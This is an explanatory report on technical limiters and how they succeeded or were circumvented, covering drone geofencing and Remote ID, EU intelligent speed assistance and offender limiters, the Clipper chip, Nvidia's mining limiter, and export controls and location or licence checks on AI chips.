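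The same data also suggest that the geofence failed to stop many flights without approval. The other 47% of flights near Daytona Beach matched no approval, and the figures near airports at Terre Haute and Columbus, Indiana, were 68% and 81%. Some of these pilots may have had another kind of permission, so these flights were not necessarily illegal. But the data come from before DJI removed its US geofence, and DJI made most of the drones detected. Either many pilots had unlocked their drones or the zones left out much of the airspace where the FAA requires approval.

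#### The critics and the firefighting aircraft

A few days before the announcement, a small DJI drone had hit a Canadian firefighting aircraft over the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles, damaging its wing and grounding it. DJI's US geofence was still in place that day, though critics cited the collision as an example of what would happen without geofencing.

Accounts differ on why the geofence didn't stop the flight. Hunterbrook Media notes that the drone may not have downloaded the temporary restriction over the fire. Moore writes in *DJI replaces geofences with advisories* that the drone's path seems to have stayed outside the restricted area, in which case even an up-to-date geofence wouldn't have stopped it. The pilot, who later pleaded guilty, had flown the drone more than a mile and lost sight of it. His lawyers said he had relied on the geofence to keep him out of trouble. If so, the geofence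 may have made him less careful.

The collision shows that geofencing could fail, but the critics worried mainly about careless or uninformed pilots in general. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, said there was "substantial evidence" that geofencing had contributed significantly to aviation safety (Engadget, *DJI will no longer block US users from flying drones*, 2025). He thought the change would matter most for pilots who knew little about airspace restrictions. Schulman had helped run the policy he was defending, but he also knew the company's data better than most outsiders.

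Wallace and colleagues also predicted more flights near airports, prisons and other protected places. An executive at DroneShield told Commercial UAV News that an increase was certain. DroneShield sells equipment for detecting and stopping drones, so it stood to gain if people believed this.

Some people suspected that DJI was retaliating against the US government, because the Commerce Department had taken a step toward banning DJI's drones ten days before the announcement. DJI denied any connection, and the timing supports the denial, since the company had begun the same change in Europe a year earlier. The threat of a ban may still have made DJI less interested in doing unpaid work for US regulators.

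Geofencing benefited airline passengers more than DJI's customers. It most annoyed professionals who bought expensive drones and often had lawful reasons to fly near airports. Banknote detection frustrated no comparable group of customers. DJI could also remove geofencing from drones it had already sold with a single software update, whereas a carmaker that abandoned a speed cap would usually have changed only its new cars.

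### Remote ID and punishment after the flight

Regulators had meanwhile chosen a different tool, Remote ID, which requires a drone to broadcast an identification number, its position and altitude, and the location of the pilot or the takeoff point. Anyone nearby with a suitable receiver can pick up the signal, and the FAA can match the number to a registered owner. DJI compares the signal to a license plate. The FAA began enforcing the rule in March 2024.

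Like the yellow dots that color printers leave on a page, Remote ID helps investigators find the person responsible. It doesn't block flights, so it doesn't delay pilots who have permission. But the signal can deter only people who know they are breaking a rule, and DJI designed its geofence largely for people who broke rules unknowingly.

Prosecutors charged a 26-year-old Texan with illegally flying a drone too close to a 2026 World Cup event in Houston, where he was trying to film a church (Skores, 2026, *Drone seizures and arrests for flying too close to World Cup events*). A geofence that included the event might have kept his drone on the ground, sparing the police a search and him a criminal charge. The warning that replaced geofencing may have appeared on his screen, but he could easily have dismissed it.

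Remote ID also has a large gap. Recreational drones that weigh less than 250 grams (about 9 ounces) don't need to broadcast, and DJI makes several popular models just under that weight. Engadget reported that pilots can switch off the signal on these drones, which the geofence used to cover. The drone that hit the firefighting aircraft was one of them. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) said it would need other methods to find the pilot, and it found him within weeks. It might not make the same effort over a drone that only strayed near a runway.

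Even when a drone broadcasts its Remote ID signal, the people who most need it often can't receive it. Wallace and colleagues found that few air traffic controllers had access to Remote ID receivers and that radar usually misses small drones. The receivers have a short range, and most flights last only minutes, so a drone may have landed before anyone can respond.

### Drone sightings since the removal

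DJI said in January 2025 that its European change had produced "no evidence of increased risk", but it published no figures to support this. The best US data are the reports of drones near airports that pilots, air traffic controllers and others send to the FAA. These reports rose 11%, from 1,674 in 2024 to 1,859 in 2025, according to ABC7 New York's *7 On Your Side investigates increase in drone sightings near NYC airports* (2026).

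That appears to support the critics, but the quarterly figures are less clear. The quarterly figures in the table come from Magill (2026), *FAA Data Shows Drone Sightings Near Airports Nearly Doubled in Second Quarter*. The figure for the first quarter of 2025 is the annual total minus the other three quarters.

| Quarter | Reported drone sightings near US airports |
|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | 406 |
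| April–June 2025 | 617 |
| July–September 2025 | 532 |
| October–December 2025 | 304 |
| January–March 2026 | 320 |
| April–June 2026 | 601 |

The near doubling in Magill's title is seasonal, because people fly drones more in warm weather. Sightings in the first half of 2026 were 10% lower than in the same months of 2025. The twelve months to June 2026 had 1,757 reports, only 5% more than 2024. If the geofence had been preventing many flights near airports, removing it should have produced a larger and more lasting increase.

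These numbers could easily hide a modest effect, though. Reports of mysterious drones over New Jersey caused a national scare in late 2024, which probably led people to report more sightings that winter, including some that were not drones. This would have inflated the figures just before and just after the US change. The total also depends on the number of drones in use and the share of pilots who have installed the update.

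Drone sightings are often doubtful, and some pilots may be seeing birds or balloons. In June 2026 the crew of a United Airlines flight reported a possible drone near Newark, but the FAA found no evidence of one. Three days later a JetBlue pilot reported hitting a drone at about 3,000 feet on the way into JFK, but an inspection found no damage to the plane. ABC7 New York cites a report of a drone near Newark at 16,000 feet, forty times the usual legal maximum.

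Collisions would be more reliable evidence, but they are too rare to show a trend. The FAA counted at least 17 confirmed or probable drone collisions with planes, helicopters and hot air balloons between 2017 and April 2026, or about two a year. Even if removing the geofence had doubled that rate, it could take years to distinguish the increase from chance.

Commercial UAV News' *Why DJI’s decision to stop geofencing hurts the NFL* (2025) reported that Dedrone, which sells drone detection systems, recorded more than 12,600 drones violating no-fly zones around US events in 2024, up 8% from 2023. Dedrone said that early 2025 figures were higher still. The increase began while the geofence was still in place, so a further rise in 2025 would not by itself show that removing the geofence caused it. Dedrone's count can also rise because the company installs more sensors.

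DJI's claim is therefore roughly right for US airports, in the sense that the available data show no clear increase in risk. But the data cannot rule out a moderate increase, and they are of little use for judging the risk near prisons, power plants or wildfires, where airline pilots are unlikely to see drones. A better test would compare Remote ID records from the same places before and after DJI removed its US geofence. Wallace and colleagues had collected a year of such records, but their study ended before the removal.

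The natural experiment is also becoming harder to interpret, because the US government has since moved to ban Chinese-made drones. Bode (2026), in *drone ban*, calls the policy protectionist and reports that consumers are angry about losing cheaper and better products. The Federal Communications Commission has proposed withdrawing approval from DJI models already on sale, according to TechRadar's *DJI slams a 'total reversal' from the FCC*. As owners replace their DJI drones with other brands, the number of flights near airports will depend partly on whether those companies choose to include geofencing.

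## Speed assistance in European and American cars, 2000 to 2026

EU law has required intelligent speed assistance (ISA), which warns or slows a speeding driver, in new models since July 6, 2022, and in every new vehicle since July 7, 2024, according to the European Commission. The mandate covers cars, vans, trucks and buses. The required system is a soft limiter, because drivers can exceed the speed limit whenever they like and can switch the system off until they next start the vehicle.

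### How the car finds the limit

The best systems combine a camera that reads road signs with a digital map of speed limits, and use satellite positioning to work out which road the car is on. The map still supplies the limit when a truck hides the sign, and the camera can read a temporary limit at roadworks that the map doesn't include. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules, calls this combination the state of the art but lets carmakers use other methods. If a numerical sign conflicts with the map, the sign takes precedence.

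To be approved, a system must show the correct limit for at least 90% of the distance on a test drive, and for at least 80% on each type of road (urban, rural and motorway). The test leaves out some of the hardest cases, such as limits that depend on the weather, the time of day or a trailer, and signs that are damaged or hidden from view. The carmaker must keep the system this accurate for at least 14 years and provide free map updates for the first seven.

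### From a flashing symbol to reduced engine power

Carmakers can choose among four responses to a driver who exceeds the limit:

- A flashing symbol followed by a sound.
- A flashing symbol followed by an accelerator pedal that vibrates or pushes back.
- A pedal that pushes back, with no other warning.
- Speed control, in which the car tries to hold itself to the limit, for example by cutting engine power. The driver can override this by pressing the pedal harder.

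The sound is the mildest of these. A driver doing 55 km/h in a 50 km/h zone hears it after about five seconds, and it can last at most five seconds. It generally doesn't have to sound again until the car slows below the limit or enters a zone with a lower one, so a driver can ignore it once and keep speeding without hearing it again on that stretch of road. If the only warning is a pedal that pushes back, it can push for up to 20 seconds.

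The European Commission set these maximum times to reduce annoyance. US law had similarly capped the seat belt buzzer at eight seconds after Congress ended the interlock mandate in 1974. Most carmakers have chosen the sound, and only a few use the pedal, according to Bodyshop Magazine's *Thatcham clarifies new EU vehicle safety regulation*.

### How Europe settled on a soft limiter

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires intelligent speed assistance (ISA) to let drivers exceed the limit it shows. Drivers must also be able to switch the system off, but it must come back on each time they start the vehicle. The regulation's preamble justifies the off switch on the grounds that bad weather or conflicting road markings might cause false warnings. The Commission's technical rules add that signs may be missing, vandalized or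 in the wrong place, so the driver remains responsible for obeying the law.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group in Brussels, favored a stronger system that would cut engine power at the speed limit, though drivers could still override it. In *Intelligent Speed Assistance specifications officially published* (2021), ETSC complained that the EU had allowed the sound-only version after "strong and sustained industry pressure", with no research to show that it worked. ETSC expected drivers to find the noise irritating and turn it off.

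ETSC also wanted switching the system off to require a sequence of actions, so that drivers would not confuse it with a brief override. EU law requires such a sequence for switching off emergency braking and lane keeping, but the final ISA rules don't. In some Renault and Dacia cars, two presses of a button restore the driver's saved settings, which can include a silenced speed warning.

Carmakers thus got a cheap way to comply, and campaigners got some form of ISA into every new car. Privacy rules prevent the police from using ISA to issue fines, because a system may not keep or transmit records of individual speeding incidents beyond what it needs to function or what other vehicle rules require. The same regulation requires a crash recorder that drivers cannot switch off, but the recorder may not store anything that identifies the car or its owner.

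### What the early trials found

Researchers had tested stronger versions of ISA for years before the EU wrote its rules. Sweden ran the largest trial, with about 5,000 vehicles in four cities between 1999 and 2002. Some vehicles warned the driver with a light and a sound, and others had a pedal that pushed back when the car reached the limit. In Lund, where 284 vehicles had the pedal, Várhelyi and colleagues (2004) found that drivers kept to the limits much better and average speeds fell, but journeys took no longer.

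A British trial tested a system that held the car to the speed limit unless the driver overrode it. The 79 participants each drove one of the cars for six months, with the system active in the middle four. Lai and Carsten (2012) found that it reduced speeding, especially the most excessive speeding. But the drivers who overrode it most tended to be the ones who would have gained the most safety from it. In an earlier, smaller British study, drivers who could choose whether to use the system tended to switch it off where other traffic was speeding.

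Few trials have tested a hard version on public roads. In the Dutch city of Tilburg, 120 people took turns driving 20 cars that could not exceed the limit in one district, except by using an emergency button. A hard limiter plainly prevents more speeding than a soft one, so the practical question is how much safety the override costs. Carsten and Tate (2005) estimated how many crashes Britain would avoid if every vehicle had ISA:

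| Version of ISA | Fall in injury crashes | Fall in fatal crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | 10% | 18% |
| Limits speed, but the driver can switch it off | 10% | 19% |
| Limits speed, with no override | 20% | 37% |

These predictions are based on the known relationship between speed and crashes, and on assumptions about how often drivers would obey or switch off the softer versions. If they are roughly right, letting drivers opt out loses about half the benefit. The middle row also suggests that a limiter achieves little more than advice if drivers who want to speed turn it off.

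In a Danish trial from 2007 to 2009, Lahrmann and colleagues (2012) gave drivers a speed warning system, a discount of up to 30% on their car insurance for not speeding, or both. Both the warning and the discount reduced speeding, and the warning had the larger effect. When the researchers turned the system off, speeding returned to its earlier level.

The Danish team also had trouble finding volunteers. They wanted 300 young drivers but got 153 people after opening the trial to all ages. This suggests that the IIHS survey, in which around 70% of US drivers said they would want ISA in return for a similar discount, may overstate how many would actually accept it. People who volunteer for any of these trials are probably also more willing than most to put up with a limiter.

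### How accurate the cars are now

Thatcham Research, a British center funded by motor insurers, tested three cars on real roads in 2026. Awan (2026), in *Real-world testing reveals weaknesses in intelligent speed assist approval framework*, reports two scores for the best and worst of them. The first is the share of the distance over which the car showed the correct speed limit, which is how the EU measures accuracy. The second is the share of speed limit changes, called "events", that the car got right.

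| Car | Correct by distance | Correct by event |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 98.39% | 90.3% |
| Worst | 91.3% | 74.3% |

The scores differ because a long motorway drive adds many miles but few changes of limit. A car can also misread a sign and correct itself soon afterward, so the error affects only a short distance. Drivers are more likely to notice the individual mistakes. On a trip with 20 changes of limit, the best car would get about two wrong and the worst about five, even though both passed the EU's 90% threshold for distance on these roads.

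All three cars sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 5 mph and 100 mph. If cruise control follows the displayed limit, these errors can make the car brake or accelerate unexpectedly. Thatcham thinks software should discard impossible readings, which seems an easy improvement.

Some errors by event cause missed warnings rather than false ones. A car that shows 40 mph in a 60 zone will warn a driver who is within the law, but a car that shows 80 mph in a 30 zone will fail to warn a driver who is speeding. A Hyundai owner told the consumer group Which? about an error of the second kind. Speeding is also common, whereas few print jobs are counterfeits and few car trips involve drunk driving. Asked about the previous month, roughly half of US drivers say they exceeded a speed limit by 15 mph or more. The ratio of correct to false warnings should therefore be much higher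 than it is for limiters aimed at rare offenses.

### How many drivers switch it off

Thatcham argues that drivers lose confidence in inaccurate systems and turn them off. Which? surveyed 1,561 UK car owners in January 2025 and found that 46% of people with a speed assistance system switched it off at least sometimes. Britain had not adopted the EU mandate by then, but most cars sold there used software designed for both markets. Most of those who disabled the system said they didn't need it, which suggests that greater accuracy alone would not persuade them to leave it on. The 42% who switched off lane keeping had different complaints, and half of them called it dangerous, annoying or distracting.

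One 75-year-old told Which? that she had considered buying an old car without such technology. Buyers of new cars in the EU can't avoid ISA by choosing another brand, but they can buy a used car instead.

The largest recent survey of driver assistance provides little evidence about ISA, although it is often cited for that purpose. The FIA European Bureau's *Assessment of ADAS and DCAS* (2026) summarizes responses from over 13,500 members of European motoring clubs and reports that many found ISA and lane keeping less reliable than adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. However, the underlying study, MdynamiX's *Assessment of Advanced Driver Assistance and Dynamic Control Assistance Systems (ADAS/DCAS)* (2025), describes a questionnaire about cruise control and lane keeping, with no comparable questions about ISA.

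The survey still helps explain why people leave a system on. Only 12.8% of drivers actively switched off adaptive cruise control, while 30.7% switched off lane keeping. The most common reason for turning off lane keeping, given by 54.4%, was that it intervened unpleasantly. No law requires adaptive cruise control, and drivers value its comfort. ISA offers less comfort and mainly interrupts the driver, so I expect its switch-off rate to be closer to lane keeping's. Almost all the drivers surveyed were from Germany, Austria or Denmark, and many were technically minded, so the rates may differ in the wider population.

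Truck drivers seem more tolerant of ISA. In a German Road Safety Council survey of more than 500 of them, 59% did not use their assistance systems continuously, but only 16% switched off ISA, while 56% switched off lane keeping. ETSC's *HGV safety systems frequently deactivated by drivers, according to German survey* (2026) attributes the deactivations to poor training. Of the drivers surveyed, 32% had received no instruction, and 53% found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying.

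The rules themselves may explain part of the difference. EU trucks already have a hard cap of 90 km/h, and the ISA rules suspend the warning when a truck is within 9 km/h of its cap, unless a sign shows a limit for trucks. Truck drivers on open motorways may therefore get few ISA warnings that could annoy them.

People can also support a mandate but avoid using the device it requires. The British road safety charity Brake found that two-thirds of drivers wanted ISA, emergency braking and drowsiness detection to be compulsory in new cars, yet 35% had switched off at least one safety feature.

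### What is known about crashes

Nobody has yet measured how the EU mandate has affected crashes. ETSC forecasts that systems able to cut engine power could reduce road deaths by 20%, but most cars have a much weaker system. An Austrian study cited by MdynamiX projects that ISA could reduce crashes by 8% in 2040.

It is too early to judge ISA by total road deaths. Deaths on EU roads fell by 2% in 2024, to 19,900, according to ETSC (2026), but ISA was compulsory in all new cars for less than half of that year. Europeans buy around 10 million new cars a year and own about 250 million, so by late 2026 only about a tenth of cars on the road could have been sold since the full mandate began. New cars also have better emergency braking and lane keeping, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of ISA.

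The EU must publish an evaluation of its vehicle safety rules by July 7, 2027, and it must cover how reliable intelligent speed assistance (ISA) is and how often it makes errors in real driving. The Commission can then propose changes to the law, and the European Transport Safety Council wants the weak technical standards revised at that point. But in December 2025 the Commission proposed freezing safety requirements for small electric cars for ten years, which could exempt them from tougher ISA standards.

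Since July 2026, all new cars and vans have also needed a system that warns distracted drivers, according to the European Commission's *Safer cars, safer roads* (2026). If the extra warnings add to the annoyance, more drivers may look for ways to silence all the alerts at once.

### American support and the California bill

US drivers prefer cars that tell them the speed limit to cars that enforce it. *Most Drivers in U.S. Support Anti-Speeding Technology in Vehicles, Survey Shows* (Parmar) reports that in the 2024 IIHS survey, more than 80% of drivers wanted their car to display the limit and more than 70% wanted an unobtrusive tone when it changed, while about half would accept a restriction on their speed. *A Holistic Inquiry of Intelligent Speed-Assist Technology* (Ghanipoor Machiani, Baradaran and Jahangiri, 2025) surveyed 286 California drivers and found a similar preference for systems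 that advise or that the driver can override. Many worried about losing control, about reliability and about who would see their data.

This support proved limited when California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 961 in January 2024. The bill would have required new vehicles from model year 2027 to have a limiter that stopped them from going more than 10 mph over the speed limit, although drivers could have disabled it temporarily. The Verge's *The surprisingly not-so-doomed effort to force U.S. drivers to stop speeding* describes opposition so fierce that Wiener rewrote the bill to require a weaker system. He attributed the reaction to "a certain cultural embrace" of the freedom to drive as one likes.

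The final version of the California bill would have required only that new cars, from model year 2030, give one brief visual and audible signal each time they exceeded the speed limit by more than 10 mph. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued that vehicle safety standards were a federal matter, that a separate California rule would create a patchwork of regulations, and that federal regulators were already evaluating intelligent speed assistance.

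Drivers' anger explains why the bill lost its limiter, but Newsom's stated objection would have applied to any state standard. His veto is therefore weak evidence that Californians would not accept a warning. The EU had an advantage because its rules cover the whole European market, so carmakers could not object to a patchwork of standards.

Employers can adopt intelligent speed assistance (ISA) on their own. New York City has put speed limiters on several hundred of its own vehicles, with a button that lets the driver override them briefly. The federal Volpe Center found that the time these vehicles spent going more than 11 mph over the limit fell by 64% relative to similar city vehicles. City employees have more reason to comply than private drivers, because their employer can see how they drive.

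### Limiters for dangerous drivers

The AAA Foundation survey found that many people who don't want a limiter themselves want one for drivers with serious speeding offenses. Several US jurisdictions have since acted on that idea. Washington, DC, passed a law in 2024 that provides for speed limiters in the cars of some convicted dangerous drivers. Virginia's law, in force since July 2026, lets a judge order a limiter for a reckless driver instead of suspending the driver's license. From 2029, people in Washington state who have lost their licenses for speeding will need a limiter to get a temporary license. The limiter will let them exceed the speed limit up to three times a month, in case of emergencies.

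These laws are too new to have produced evidence about crashes. The closest precedent is the alcohol interlock, which courts and licensing agencies have imposed on drunk drivers since the 1980s. The driver blows into a tube, and the car will not start if the sample contains more than a small amount of alcohol. The driver must give further samples during the drive, so that a drunk driver cannot rely on a sober friend to start the car. The device also records failed tests and signs of tampering, which the authorities can review.

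Interlocks work well while they are in the car. In a randomized trial in Maryland, Beck and colleagues (1999) assigned 1,387 drivers with several alcohol offenses to an interlock program or to the usual conditions for getting a license back. Over the following year, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic offense, compared with 6.7% of the others, a reduction of 64%. Elder and colleagues (2011) reviewed 15 studies and found that re-arrests for drunk driving fell by a median of 67%.

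Most of the benefit ends when the device is removed. Willis and colleagues (2004) reviewed the Maryland trial and 13 less rigorous ones, and found no evidence that interlocks reduced offending after removal. The Danish ISA drivers likewise returned to speeding. A limiter can prevent an act without changing the person's wish to do it, so a court that orders one for six months probably gets about six months of protection.

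Treatment may extend the interlock's benefit. Florida sends interlock users who repeatedly fail the breath test to an alcohol program, and Voas and colleagues (2016) found that those who went had 32% fewer repeat offenses than a comparison group in the four years after the interlock was removed. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in other ways. There is no obvious equivalent treatment for people who like driving fast, but a court could at least use a speed limiter's records to see who still tries to speed.

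The other weakness is that many offenders never get an interlock. Some say they have no car, wait out the suspension, or drive illegally. A driver whose car has a speed limiter could likewise borrow a car without one. State laws that require interlocks for every convicted drunk driver have therefore had smaller effects than the trials might suggest. McGinty and colleagues (2017) estimated that these laws led to a 7% reduction in the rate of fatal crashes involving a driver over the legal alcohol limit. Teoh and colleagues (2021), using different methods, estimated a 26% reduction in the number of such drivers in fatal crashes.

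Requiring speed limiters only for offenders also avoids the main political problem of a general mandate. Few voters expect to have to use one, and even offenders may prefer a limiter to the usual alternative, losing the right to drive. The EU requires every new vehicle to support a standard connection for alcohol interlocks, which makes them easier to install. The connection costs sober drivers almost nothing and never stops their cars from starting.

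### Is a limiter with an off switch worth requiring?

Supporters of the EU's approach can point out that people often stick with a default. Because ISA comes back on at every start, a driver who dislikes it has to turn it off on each trip. Over half of the speed assistance users in the Which? survey never turned it off. Some speeding is also accidental, and a driver who has missed a sign may be glad of a reminder. The mandate also puts cameras or maps in every new car, so a later law could require a stronger response at little extra cost. The soft limiter requirement has stayed in force for more than four years, whereas the hard seat belt interlock of 1974 lasted little more than one.

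The opposing view is that a default does little good if the most dangerous drivers reject it. The British trial supports this, since the drivers with the most to gain overrode the limiter most. Carsten and Tate estimated that advisory ISA would prevent 18% of fatal crashes. If the 46% of users who sometimes switch it off always did, a rough calculation puts the benefit at about 10% if they were average drivers, and lower if they were the fastest. The 18% estimate also did not cover a warning sound that stops after five seconds.

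I think the warning sound is a bigger problem than the off switch. Drivers could also override the systems in Lund and in the British trial, but those systems still reduced speeding because the car resisted for as long as the driver stayed at the limit. Current EU rules already allow carmakers to install speed control and keep the off switch. Few have a reason to do so, since a chime is cheaper and buyers who dislike speed control can choose a rival's car.

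Data that could test this may already exist. The European Commission required carmakers to report the share of driving time or distance with ISA switched on, with separate figures for the sound, the vibration, the resisting pedal and speed control. National authorities were due to send the combined figures to the Commission every six months from July 2024. The rules also called for an assessment of the different versions by the end of 2025, but the Commission does not seem to have published one.

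## Limits built into chips, from the Clipper chip to AI processors, 1993 to 2026

EU law requires speed assistance in cars to have an off switch. People who want a limiter that nobody can switch off have often proposed building it into a chip, because circuits are much harder to alter than programs. The US government tried this in 1993 with a chip for encrypted phone calls, and Nvidia tried something similar in 2021 with graphics cards, but neither limiter lasted. Congress may soon require exporters to track the processors that run AI, possibly through the chips themselves.

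### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the National Security Agency (NSA) had designed to encrypt phone calls. AT&T had been planning to sell a device that would make calls unintelligible to anyone listening in, including the police. The administration persuaded AT&T to instead use Clipper, which would protect calls from everyone except the US government.

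Every Clipper chip had its own secret key. The government split each key in two and gave one half to the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the other to the Treasury Department, an arrangement called key escrow. When two people started a call, their phones agreed on a temporary key for it. The chip then sent a short block of data containing its ID number and a copy of the temporary key encrypted with the chip's secret key. Police with a wiretap order could read the ID number, get both halves of the secret key from the agencies, and decrypt the call. To stop users from leaving the block out, the receiving chip would not decrypt a call without a valid one.

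Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (1994) that this check was weak enough for a user to forge the block. The receiving chip tested the block with a checksum that had only 65,536 possible values, so someone who kept trying random blocks would eventually find one that passed but contained no usable key. The user could then use the NSA's encryption without giving the government access. Blaze's search took most of an hour. That was too slow for most phone calls but feasible for email, which a related chip could encrypt.

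The flaw embarrassed the government, but Clipper already had few buyers. Its use was voluntary, and free encryption software had been available since 1991. In a Time/CNN poll in March 1994, 80% of Americans opposed the chip after the interviewer described it. The Justice Department bought about 9,000 of AT&T's devices, but hardly anyone else wanted them, and by 1996 the chip was effectively defunct.

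Foreign customers had even less reason to buy it, because the keys to their phones would have been held in Washington. The government also restricted exports of other strong encryption, according to the RAND study *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024). Companies generally could not export products above a certain strength unless they reserved a key for authorized requests. Vermeer finds some evidence that American software companies lost market share to foreign rivals that did not face these rules. The restrictions probably slowed the spread of strong encryption, but the users who most worried the NSA could still get it.

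The export rules also did lasting damage to security. Engineers built an option for weak, "export-grade" encryption into technical standards, and it stayed there after the government had largely dropped the restrictions. Vermeer links the practice to vulnerabilities that researchers were still finding in emergency services' radios in 2023.

### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

In early 2021, gamers often could not find a graphics card at the normal price. People could also use the cards to earn money by "mining" the cryptocurrency Ethereum, which meant doing repetitive calculations in return for new coins. Jon Peddie Research, a market research firm, estimated that miners and speculators bought a quarter of the graphics processors shipped for PCs in the first three months of that year.

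Nvidia, the largest maker of these cards, announced in February that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half speed. It also introduced a separate line of processors for miners, which had no video output. Nvidia said it wanted gamers to get the gaming cards. Skeptics noticed that the separate line also benefited Nvidia, because miners could not later sell those processors to gamers as cheap second-hand cards.

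The limiter was designed to detect Ethereum mining, which used one fixed, public algorithm that read from the card's memory in a distinctive pattern. The driver, the software that lets a computer use the card, looked for signs of that algorithm and slowed the card when it found them. Nvidia said that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's built-in software would prevent anyone from removing the limit.

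Less than three weeks after the card went on sale, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit on some cards. A test driver it had posted for developers contained leftover internal code that let them mine at full speed. Nvidia withdrew the driver, but copies were already circulating online. It then changed new units of the card so they would not run with the old driver, and added the limiter to most of its other gaming cards.

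By the summer of 2021 miners had software that brought the cards up to about 70% of their normal speed by avoiding the pattern that triggered the limiter. In May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a program that restored full speed on most models. This was a class break, since miners needed only to download the program. Four months later Ethereum switched to a system that doesn't use mining, so the limiter no longer had a purpose.

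The limiter rarely blocked anything by mistake, because games do not look much like mining. It is hard to say whether it helped gamers, since cards sold for far more than their list prices throughout 2021 and became cheaper in 2022, when the price of Ethereum collapsed and mining became less profitable anyway. Nvidia did not keep the miners as customers for long. Sales of its special mining processors fell from $266 million in one quarter of 2021 to $24 million two quarters later.

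### Slower chips for China

AI developers use larger relatives of these graphics cards to train and run their models. In October 2022 the US government restricted exports of the fastest ones to China, to slow China's progress in military and other advanced AI. The rule applied to chips that exceeded two limits, one on processing performance and one on the speed at which a chip exchanges data with others. Nvidia responded by selling versions that fell below one of the limits:

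| Chip for China | Based on | What Nvidia reduced | When the US restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A800 (2022) | A100 | Data exchange, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second | October 2023 |
| H800 (2023) | H100 | Data exchange, from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second | October 2023 |
| H20 (2024) | H100 | Processing performance, by about 85% | April 2025 |

These chips had hard limiters, since their circuits could have done more. No buyer is publicly known to have restored the missing performance. These limiters have worked better technically than the mining limiter, probably because Nvidia disabled parts of the chips instead of relying on a driver to recognize a forbidden use.

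Buyers found ways to work around the slower links. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and reported the results in December 2024. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. The model was competitive with leading American ones, so the slower links seem to have required some extra engineering but otherwise hindered DeepSeek little.

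The H20 was much slower at the calculations that dominate training, but it had fast memory, which matters more for running a finished model. Chinese companies bought it in large numbers, with sales of $4.6 billion in the quarter when the US began requiring a license. The US later allowed some sales of the more powerful H200. By December 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling it in China, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026).

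Other buyers avoided the slower chips by smuggling in unrestricted ones. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In March 2026 prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers (*Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case*, Bloomberg Government, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged to senators in December that smugglers are getting computers with the company's chips into China.

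Chinese companies could also legally rent restricted chips in other countries until recently. The Commerce Department closed much of this gap with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Overseas data centers now need a US license to supply Chinese companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, according to *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026). If the points are the same units as in the 2023 export rules, that equals about 760 H100s.

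### Chips that report their location

An exporter can check where a chip is going, but often loses track of it after the first sale. One idea is to have the chip help prove where it is. A satellite receiver would help little, because signals are weak inside a data center and fairly easy to fake. Most proposals instead rely on measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message.

A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a key that only it holds. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the signed answer comes back after one millisecond, the chip can be at most 100 km away, because the signal had to go there and back. A chip in southern Malaysia could answer a server in Singapore within a few milliseconds, while a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would need at least 26 milliseconds. Delays can make a chip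 seem farther away than it is, but the answer can't arrive faster than light allows.

This could show that a chip is not in China, but little more. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, so the check could not reliably tell one data center from another nearby. It also can't show who is using a chip. Processors that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia would pass the test, which is why the new rule on remote access relies on licenses and customer records.

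A smuggler could disconnect the chip, but its missed checks would alert the exporter. To make a smuggled chip seem to be in Malaysia, he would have to extract its secret key and put the key in another device there. This should take a lot of work if each chip has its own well-protected key, because he would have to repeat the process for every chip. A flaw in the software that handles the keys could let him do it for every chip of a given model with little work. Nvidia says only its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can sign reports about themselves, according to a Tech Times article that Voltgrid News cites. The article adds that an attacker with enough money and skill could fake a chip's location.

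A chip that fails a location check of this kind keeps working, just as a printer that adds tracking dots still prints the page, so the check isn't strictly a limiter. American officials cannot seize a processor in Shenzhen, but they could stop the company that bought it from getting more. The check would therefore mainly deter the intermediary, because it wants to stay in business.

### Chips that need a license to run

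A stronger proposal would let a chip run at full speed only while it held a valid license, a signed code that expires after a set time or amount of computing. RAND's *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp et al., 2024) calls one version offline licensing, because the owner can load the code without connecting the chip to the internet. A smuggled chip would slow down or stop when its license ran out.

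A license could limit how much a chip computes, but it would not reveal what the chip was computing. Regulators might want a chip that blocks only the training of dangerous models, but Nvidia's mining limiter suggests that this would be difficult. Ethereum mining was a single calculation that never changed, and miners still disguised it. AI training takes many forms and uses much of the same arithmetic as running a model or simulating the weather.

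Forging a license would require either a flaw in the software that checks it or the issuer's signing key. Someone who stole that key could unlock every chip at once, and companies do lose such keys. In February 2022 hackers broke into Nvidia and stole two certificates it had used to sign software. Criminals then used the certificates to make malware look legitimate. The hackers also demanded that Nvidia remove its mining limiter.

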